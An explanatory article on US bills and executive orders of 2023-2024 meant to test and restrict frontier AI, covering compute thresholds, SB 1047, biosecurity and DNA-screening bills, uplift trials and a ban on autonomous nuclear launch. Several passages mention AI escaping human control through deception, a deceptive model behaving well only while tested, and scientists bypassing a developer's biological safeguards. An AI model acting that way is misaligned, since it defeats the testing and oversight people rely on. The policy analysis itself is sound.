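# US bills of 2023 and 2024 to test and restrict dangerous AI systems

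## What the bills responded to and the terms they used

In 2023 and 2024, members of Congress and several state legislatures proposed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The main dangers they named were help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, and systems acting without human control. Some proposals would only have required the government to study these dangers. Others would have required companies to test their models, and a few would have let an official forbid the release of a model that failed. None of the federal bills became law. The California legislature passed the best-known state bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

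A model in this sense is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that runs it. Developers set the numbers through training, in which a computer makes predictions over enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve later predictions. Because developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, they have to test a finished model to find out what it can do, which is why so many of the bills address testing.

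### What moved legislators in 2023

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described human-level results on a range of professional and academic tests. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the earlier GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. The GPT-4 ranking was probably too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training language models for legal reasoning, cites a reanalysis by Martinez (2023) that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test takers, and at the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys on the written parts. Even on these lower figures, GPT-4 was a large improvement over GPT-3.5. OpenAI also attached a long account of foreseeable risks, including cybersecurity and proliferation.

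On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee took testimony from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Many of the proposals in later bills already appear in the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Altman suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted independent scientists to examine models before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with their support for a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming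 to the Senate to plead for regulation.

Several senators wanted to act quickly because they regretted that Congress had not regulated social media early on. But much of the questioning was about election misinformation, jobs, songwriters' copyright and local news, so the hearing alone does not explain why so many bills came to focus on weapons and loss of control.

The bills also responded to warnings from inside the field. In March 2023, Elon Musk and many others signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development, and a second statement followed on 30 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). The second was a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists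 among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement didn't explain how AI could cause extinction or propose a policy, and it is weak evidence about how large the risk is, but it made it hard to dismiss the worry as one held only by outsiders.

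Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) lists the witnesses as Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. *The Future is Here* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts this as the full committee's fifth AI hearing of the year and notes that the White House had obtained voluntary commitments on AI risk the week before.

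### Executive Order 14110

President Biden acted before Congress did, signing *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies under powers that Congress has already granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industry and national defence, to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be altered to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

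Companies had to tell the government about training they had under way or planned, about who held the weights and how they protected them, and about the results of red-teaming, which is testing in which people deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. Since nobody can know a model's abilities before it exists, the order also contained a stand-in measured in arithmetic. Until the Secretary of Commerce wrote better criteria, the reporting duty applied to two groups of models:

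- any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations;
- any model whose training used more than 10^23 operations and relied primarily on biological sequence data, such as the letter strings of DNA or proteins.

Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had a separate duty to report. The order contains no explanation of why the threshold for biology was a thousand times lower. The likely reason is that models of genes and proteins are far smaller than chatbots, so a threshold written for chatbots would have covered none of them.

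These duties required little more than reporting, and they gave no official the power to stop a release. Before the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had issued testing guidance, a company had to hand over results only if it had done red-teaming on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, or self-replication.

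Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, as one of 78 entries listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He confirmed the revocation to the House in March, in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Another order that January, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order. By the time Trump revoked Biden's order, legislators had copied its numbers into bills, where they remained.

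### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of it above which a rule applies. The figures 10^26 and 10^20 look alike and measure different things: the first is a total, like the distance a car has covered, and the second is a speed. Two of the bills take over the order's cluster size of 10^20 operations per second, and dividing one figure by the other gives the time such a cluster would need to reach the threshold:

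10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds

At full capacity, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. No cluster sustains full capacity, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of capacity, it would take 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same cluster would pass the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in under 17 minutes at full capacity and in about 42 minutes at 40%.

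One can also estimate training computation from the size of the model and the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens then takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26, operations.

This number appeals to legislators because a developer can work it out before training starts and an inspector can check it afterwards. But it does not measure danger. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so models below a fixed threshold can come to have the abilities it was meant to catch. The drafters of SB 1047 tried to allow for this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March 2024 version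 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also to any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. The models a bill applies to are its "covered models", and every bill defines them differently.

### Kinds of harm

Legislators had at least three problems in mind, each requiring a different test and a duty on a different party. Much of the confusion about these bills comes from treating "dangerous AI" as a single problem.

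The most familiar danger is misuse by people, in which a model helps someone who already wants to do harm. Two of the three examples in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model are of this kind. One is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other is enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Measuring this danger requires studying what people achieve when they use the model.

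A system acting with little oversight can cause harm without a malicious user. Biden's remaining example was a model that escapes human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The March 2024 version of SB 1047 included a similar harm, damage of at least $500 million by a model that autonomously does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Russell described the long-run version of the problem in his July 2023 testimony to senators, published as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He wrote that he studies how people can keep power forever over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. Testers looking for this kind of risk examine the model's own behaviour, but a deceptive model might behave well during the test.

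Letting AI make weapons decisions is a separate concern from misuse and loss of control. At the May hearing, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked Altman whether AI could let a drone select its own target. Altman thought the country should not allow it. Graham asked whether it could be done, and Altman said "Sure." The objection is to handing over the decision at all, so a system can do harm even when it works exactly as its owners intended, and testing the model cannot resolve the objection. The rule has to bind the government or the armed forces, whereas rules against misuse and loss of control mostly bind developers.

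Misuse by people and harmful acts by a model on its own can overlap, particularly in cyberattacks. A criminal may direct a model to attack a hospital network, or a model given a loosely worded task may break into the network unprompted. The damage could be identical, but a law that covers only what users do would not apply to the second case.

### Testing, uplift and open weights

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. It may be a set of exam questions, a simulated computer network to attack, or a trial with human subjects. Success shows that the model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have prompted it badly and a more patient user may later succeed. Marcus added at the May hearing that a test score shows less about how a model handles something new the more the test overlaps with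 its training data, and that outsiders did not know what GPT-4's training data contained.

Red-teaming is adversarial evaluation. Biden's order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", usually done by dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's methods. Red-teaming is good at finding failures that nobody had thought to look for, but poor at showing how often they would occur in ordinary use.

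Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other available sources. Suppose 10 of 100 untrained people complete a laboratory task using textbooks and a search engine, and 15 of another 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 5 percentage points, or 50% more successes. The result depends on the comparison group, and the model would look more dangerous if the first group had no search engine. SB 1047 applied the idea by counting only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Read literally, this wording would have prevented a developer from defending its model by pointing to a rival's covered model that gave the same help.

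An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer has published, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, and this can remove its safeguards at a small fraction of the original cost. Publication lets outside researchers study a model and small firms build on it, but the developer cannot recall the copies. Biden's order cites both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks", and he left the choice of policy to a public consultation. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 held developers responsible for dangerous abilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, which would clearly affect anyone publishing weights.

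### Legal tools

The proposals draw on five kinds of legal instrument, and most combine two or more.

- A duty on government to study. Congress or the president orders an agency to assess a risk and report by a certain date. Biden gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI might assist CBRN threats, and had the Defense Department commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Developers need not change anything.
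- Voluntary standards. An agency publishes methods that developers may follow. The 2023 commitments were voluntary, and so is government access under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes classified tests of cyber ability for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", a decision that, in the text from the Federal Register, belongs to the director of the National Security Agency. Developers may then give the government 30 days' access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).
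- Mandatory testing. The developer must evaluate its model and usually document the results, but may remain the judge of whether to release it.
- Licensing, or a power to block release. Under licensing an activity is unlawful until an authority permits it. A blocking power leaves the developer free to proceed unless an official objects. Either one normally involves pre-deployment review, a government check before a model becomes available outside the company. Graham's comparison was the nuclear power station, which nobody may build without a licence, and he wanted an agency able to take the licence away again. A licensing regime under an independent body heads the five parts of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists them.
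- Liability after harm. Injured people or a state attorney general go to court, and the developer pays if it fell short of a legal standard. The usual standard is reasonable care, the care a sensible person would take in the circumstances. Montgomery said IBM had long favoured it. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection of Section 230, the federal provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

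A bill on nuclear launch fits none of these, since it restricts the government's own conduct.

The deepest disagreement is over how early the law should step in. Liability doesn't require officials to predict harm, and it creates no paperwork for harmless products. But it works badly for the disasters these bills were about. A company can't pay more than it owns, and damages can't compensate people who have died, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest where the harm is largest. Licensing can stop a dangerous model in time if the licensing office can tell it from a safe one, but in 2023 the tests for doing so were at an early stage. Licensing also favours firms rich enough to go through the process. IBM proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. That is sensible for a hiring tool, where an employer is answerable for how it uses the software. It helps less against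 someone building a weapon, who will ignore requirements such as impact assessments.

### How the proposals ended

To become law, a federal bill needs a majority in both the House and the Senate for the same text, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. All of this must happen within a single two-year Congress. Most bills never leave the committee that first receives them. They lapse without a vote when the Congress ends, and a sponsor who still wants one has to reintroduce it under a new number. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and every unpassed federal bill in the table below lapsed with it, seventeen days before Trump revoked Biden's order.

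State legislatures follow their own calendars, and a governor can veto the bills they pass. Federal law can also preempt, or displace, state law, but Congress passed no law that did this for frontier models in 2023 or 2024.

Dates in the table are those of introduction or, for the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, of publication.

| Proposal | Date | Sponsor | Main tool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
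| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act | April 2023 | Sen. Markey, Rep. Lieu | Restriction on the government itself | Lapsed |
| Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, with a companion bill on public health preparedness | July 2023 | Sens. Markey and Budd | Duty to study | Lapsed |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Sens. Blumenthal and Hawley | Licensing | Not introduced as a bill in that Congress |
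| New York Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act | October 2023 | Assembly Member Vanel | Licensing | Not enacted |
| Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | November 2023 | Sens. Thune and Klobuchar | Standards and self-certification | Lapsed |
| Hawaii SB 2572 | January 2024 | State senators | Proof of safety before release | Not enacted |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | State Sen. Wiener | Mandatory testing and liability | Passed; vetoed September 2024 |
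| Colorado SB 24-205 | April 2024 | State Sen. Rodriguez | Reasonable care in high-risk decisions | Signed May 2024; start later postponed |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | April 2024 | Sens. Cantwell and Young | Voluntary standards and a testing institute | Lapsed |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | December 2024 | Sen. Romney | Federal review with power to block release | Lapsed |

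## Bills to assess AI's part in biological attacks

In July 2023 Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced two Senate bills on the danger that AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Both assigned work to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and neither placed requirements on companies. In the announcement from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2023), Markey argued that the government had fallen behind on dangerous technologies before and should not do so again. Four organisations endorsed one of the two bills, on risk assessment, among them the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

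The sponsors had little evidence. *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, cited two studies. One, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 (Budd's office dated it to 2019), showed that AI could quickly design highly toxic compounds. The researchers used software meant for drug discovery, not chatbots, and made none of the compounds. The other was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Budd's office summarised as showing that chatbots can help untrained people develop viruses with pandemic potential. That claim goes beyond what the exercise measured. The students spent about an hour collecting answers from chatbots. They did no laboratory work, and no second group tried the same task with a search engine.

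### What the two bills required

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (S. 2399) has about a page of operative text. It would give a new duty to the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, the HHS official who plans for epidemics and attacks, who "shall conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities" on whether advances in AI could be used to develop new pathogens, bioweapons or chemical weapons. The bill lists open-source models and large language models as examples. It covers both intentional and unintentional development, which would include a scientist who uses a design tool in good faith and accidentally creates something dangerous.

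The bill would have let the Assistant Secretary finish an assessment without publishing anything. After the compulsory duty, it lists things the work "may include", and one of these is a summary of the assessment in the National Health Security Strategy, which HHS prepares every four years. The official summary, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), correctly treats this as an example of what the Assistant Secretary might do. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI laws and bills, lists it as a requirement. Most descriptions of the bill also say the Assistant Secretary would report the results, and Budd's office promised a report to Congress.

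S. 2399 also set no deadline, provided no funding, and gave HHS no power to obtain a model or a company's test results. HHS could have downloaded open-weight models and tested them itself, but for the most capable closed models it would have depended on what the developers chose to share.

The second bill, S. 2346, was more exacting. The U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023) would have required the Secretary of HHS to submit a strategy to Congress within 180 days of enactment, after consulting people who develop medical countermeasures and people who understand AI. The strategy would have had to set out the department's duties and goals, with measures of success, and identify gaps in public health capacity and ways to fill them. It would also have had to address, at a minimum, the use of AI to develop biological weapons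 and to design viruses and bacteria that resist treatment. The bill did not require the strategy to cover chemical weapons, which Budd's office mentioned when describing the bill, although the Secretary could have added them.

S. 2346 mainly dealt with coping with an attack. A final clause added responses under the strategy to the federal emergency responses that the Assistant Secretary already coordinates. Such preparation is sensible work for a health department, since vaccines and hospital beds are useful whether a pathogen came from an AI-assisted attacker, a laboratory accident or nature. It would not change what AI developers build or release. AGORA classes both bills as applying to government and not to the private sector, and the texts support this.

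### The House companion and the fate of the bills

Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, led H.R. 4704, the House version of S. 2399. The law firm Akin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) misnumbers it as H.R. 4702. The official text of H.R. 4702, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023), shows that it is a separate bill on synthetic DNA, which Eshoo also introduced on 18 July. The legislative tracker LegiScan's entry for H.R. 4704, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), links the bill to S. 2399.

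None of these bills got a committee vote of its own. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) lists the last action on S. 2399 as its referral to the Senate's health committee on 19 July 2023, the day it was formally introduced. H.R. 4704 reached a health subcommittee two days later and stayed there. S. 2346 also did not advance past referral.

The obvious way to pass the two Senate bills was to add them to the renewal of the pandemic preparedness law, which was due by the end of September 2023. Both would have amended a section of the Public Health Service Act that comes from that law and sets out the Assistant Secretary's job. Markey and Budd sat on the health committee, which approved a renewal bill in the same week that they introduced their bills. But Congress never finished the renewal, so including the two proposals in it would not have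 made them law. Negotiators put a version of the renewal into the large spending package of December 2024, but House leaders dropped it when the package collapsed.

Budd and Markey reintroduced the strategy bill, the U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025), as S. 501 on 10 February 2025. It went to the same committee and was still there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025). Other members have taken up parts of the risk-assessment idea. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cites S. 4363, which would have the next federal biodefense assessment cover the risks of engineering biology, and S. 3952, which partly addresses the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological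 and other threats.

Much of the studying happened anyway, because Biden's executive order of October 2023 told other departments to do it. In March 2025, the National Academies published the biosecurity study that the order had requested, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. It concluded that AI tools could help design simple biological molecules but could not yet design a new virus from scratch. Within months, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported making working viruses with genomes written by an AI model, though these viruses infect only bacteria. A one-off study of this subject goes out of date quickly, but S. 2399 did list regular monitoring among the things the official might do.

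### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

H.R. 4702 takes a different approach. An AI model can produce only information, so someone has to turn a design into physical material before it can hurt anyone. Laboratories usually do this by ordering custom DNA from a company or by making it in-house on a benchtop synthesizer. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs must be synthesized and then tested before anyone knows whether they are of practical use.

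A check at the point of manufacture works the same way whether the customer used an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, a foreign model that American law can't reach, or no AI at all. Nobody has to set a compute threshold or predict what a model will be able to do.

Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the screening process from inside the industry. The supplier compares each order with databases of sequences linked to pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Many suppliers follow a common protocol, but it is voluntary. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can take business from one that doesn't.

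The databases work best when a dangerous order resembles something already known, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its harmful function. The Congressional Research Service attributes a similar concern to NIST. The check therefore has to improve as design tools improve, though it doesn't depend on knowing which model a customer used. It also doesn't protect against chemical weapons, which S. 2399 covered.

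#### The bills of 2023

Nucleic acid screening had been mostly voluntary until then. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces its history from 2002, when scientists first built a poliovirus chemically, through the screening software that private groups developed in the mid-2000s, and describes the whole progression as reactive.

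Eshoo's Securing Gene Synthesis Act, with a Senate version numbered S. 2400, would have made screening compulsory. HHS would first have weighed the costs and benefits of different rules and then issued a regulation with these main parts:

- suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of the equipment, must screen for misuse;
- HHS verifies that they do, and may charge fees to pay for enforcement;
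- federal agencies, and anyone receiving federal funds, may buy only from verified suppliers.

The definition of a supplier covered any entity making the product for delivery to a customer in the United States, so a foreign company selling to an American laboratory would have had to comply. Eshoo defined the length of DNA that triggers screening by function, as the shortest product long enough for an unambiguous analysis of its potential misuse, which would have let HHS tighten the rule as screening improved. The enforcement clause appears to contain a drafting error, because it allowed the government to withdraw research funding for violations of a paragraph on fees, while the duty on funded buyers is in the next paragraph.

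Budd and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, introduced a milder bill, S. 2356. According to the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023), HHS had not updated its voluntary guidance for suppliers since 2010. Congress Docket's *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023) shows that the bill would have required an update with recommendations on screening and record-keeping, and that it also stalled after referral to committee.

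#### Federal rules since 2024

The executive branch adopted part of the idea while Congress did nothing. Under Biden's AI order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. Its central rule, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from suppliers that followed the framework. Markey had already credited Biden's order with advancing measures from his own bill, in a statement included in *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, from the Office of Congresswoman Julia Brownley.

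In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The new framework is considerably stricter. Recipients of federal life-sciences money must buy only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that NIST has verified. Suppliers must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Apart from limited offline use, a benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution.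 The rules take full effect in October 2027.

Biosecurity researchers gave the policy qualified praise. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who co-wrote the 2023 classroom exercise, welcomed it as a start, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. But he thought people could evade the length limit by splitting up their orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that some routes to a dangerous pathogen don't involve synthetic DNA. She also said that the rules on benchtop machines cover only new ones, leaving the many already in use open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to exchange or buy back older machines but doesn't require it.

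The larger gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. Eshoo's bill included a duty on all suppliers to the American market and a purchasing rule for people with federal money. The 2026 policy has only the purchasing rule. A president can impose that rule alone by attaching conditions to grants, but a later president can undo it. NIST's part also depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

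Two bipartisan bills would extend gene synthesis screening to all suppliers. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would require screening by every supplier selling to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) shows it in committee. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the House bill with the Senate's S. 3741 and pass the result early in 2027, which would require reintroducing the legislation in the new Congress.

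Support for a compulsory screening rule is unusually wide. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for one, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers' support is more telling, since the work would fall on them and not on the AI companies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists the manufacturers' backing among the reasons for the idea's political momentum, but also lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, among the risks.

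### How much AI helps

The early evidence on whether AI helps attackers was reassuring, but it is now mainly of historical interest. In January 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, a policy research organisation, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They had small teams play attackers and plan a biological attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models from 2023. Experts graded how workable the plans were. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups, and none of the plans was good. However, the main comparison included only about a dozen teams, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

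*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which OpenAI published the same month, described a larger trial. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and the experts with GPT-4 had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Graders marked the written answers out of 10. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had testified to the Senate in May 2023, objected that OpenAI's correction for making many comparisons had hidden a worrying result.

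Both studies graded writing, and a person who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. There was no large randomised trial of the laboratory work until 2026.

#### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks chosen as safe stand-ins for skills that someone making a biological weapon might need. The trial ran from June to August 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group a participant was in.

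The main measure was the share of people who completed the core sequence of tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models gave no detectable help on this measure.

The group with language models did, however, have the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, including one where the gap was 68.8% to 55.3%. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a typical task was 1.4 times as likely to succeed with a model, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

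Only nine people in total finished the sequence, which limits what the main result can rule out. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial of this size would reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to about 22%, but would probably miss a doubling. The result is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence against a modest effect.

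SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND later analyzed transcripts of the participants' conversations to see why the models hadn't helped more. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Many people had assumed that the obstacle was tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that comes from practice and that text can't convey. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, later models may help more, because developers can be expected to reduce errors faster than anyone can teach hand skills through text.

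#### The developers' decisions

AI companies were more worried about models of the same generation. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, which it reserves for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had this ability, but had not confirmed it. In one of its tests, a small group using the model to write plans for acquiring a weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as a group with only the internet.

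OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its own safety framework. It too called the step a precaution and said it did not have definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It has applied the same label to later models, including GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

These decisions are compatible with the laboratory trial because the two addressed different questions. Hong and colleagues tested whether novices with a model did measurably better, and couldn't show that they did. The companies needed to know whether they could rule out serious help, which an interval reaching 2.62 does not allow. A company that waits for proof of uplift before adding safeguards will add them too late, so it makes sense to act when serious help can't be ruled out. But a company's announcement that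 a model has reached a biological threshold is therefore not a finding that the model gives dangerous uplift.

The tests also measure different things. Models do very well on written questions. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of difficult troubleshooting questions correctly, against 22.1% for expert virologists answering in their own specialities. A novice in a laboratory has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and do the work by hand. Trained people may get more from the same model, as the experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial seem to have done, but a trial of novices can't show how much more.

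All these trials compared access to a model with access to the internet alone. Two bills would have put a similar comparison into law. Senator Romney's bill of December 2024 included it as "baseline risk", and SB 1047 included it in its definition of critical harm, which covered mass casualties from biological weapons.

Evidence from actual use is even scarcer. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had bypassed the biological safeguards on its models. Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm.

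## The bill against nuclear launch by an autonomous system

On 26 April 2023, three months before the biosecurity bills, Senator Markey and three House members announced a stricter bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The House members were Democrats Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Ken Buck of Colorado. The bill would have cut off federal money for letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, outside human control. Common Dreams reported that Markey wanted only humans to hold the power to command, control and launch these weapons.

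The bill placed no duties on AI developers and did not address harmful actions that general-purpose models take without human oversight, which SB 1047 later covered.

### What the bill would have forbidden

The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) has a single operative section. No federal money, in any fiscal year, could go towards using "an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" for either of two purposes:

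- to launch a nuclear weapon;
- to select or engage targets for the purposes of launching one.

The bill takes the term "autonomous weapons system" from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, where it means a system that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. It defines "meaningful human control" as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use.

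The bill classes a weapon as autonomous by what it can do, regardless of how people operate it. The military could still have used a system able to pick its own targets under meaningful human control, which required that people actually choose the targets and decide when, where and how to strike.

Markey's bill would have set a stricter standard than the Pentagon's own directive, which asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive does not require manual control. A commander can assess the situation, decide to deploy a weapon, and then let it operate by itself. The bill would have ruled this out for nuclear weapons, because no human would control the selection of targets.

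The sponsors chose a funding ban because the executive branch can spend only the money that Congress provides. The ban covers "any fiscal year", so it would have been permanent, unlike the many spending restrictions that Congress has to renew every year. But it covers only money spent to *use* such a system, so the Pentagon could apparently still have researched, built and bought one. The bill has no penalty of its own. Since no court could undo a launch, its main effect would have come in peacetime, when lawyers and budget officials review planned systems.

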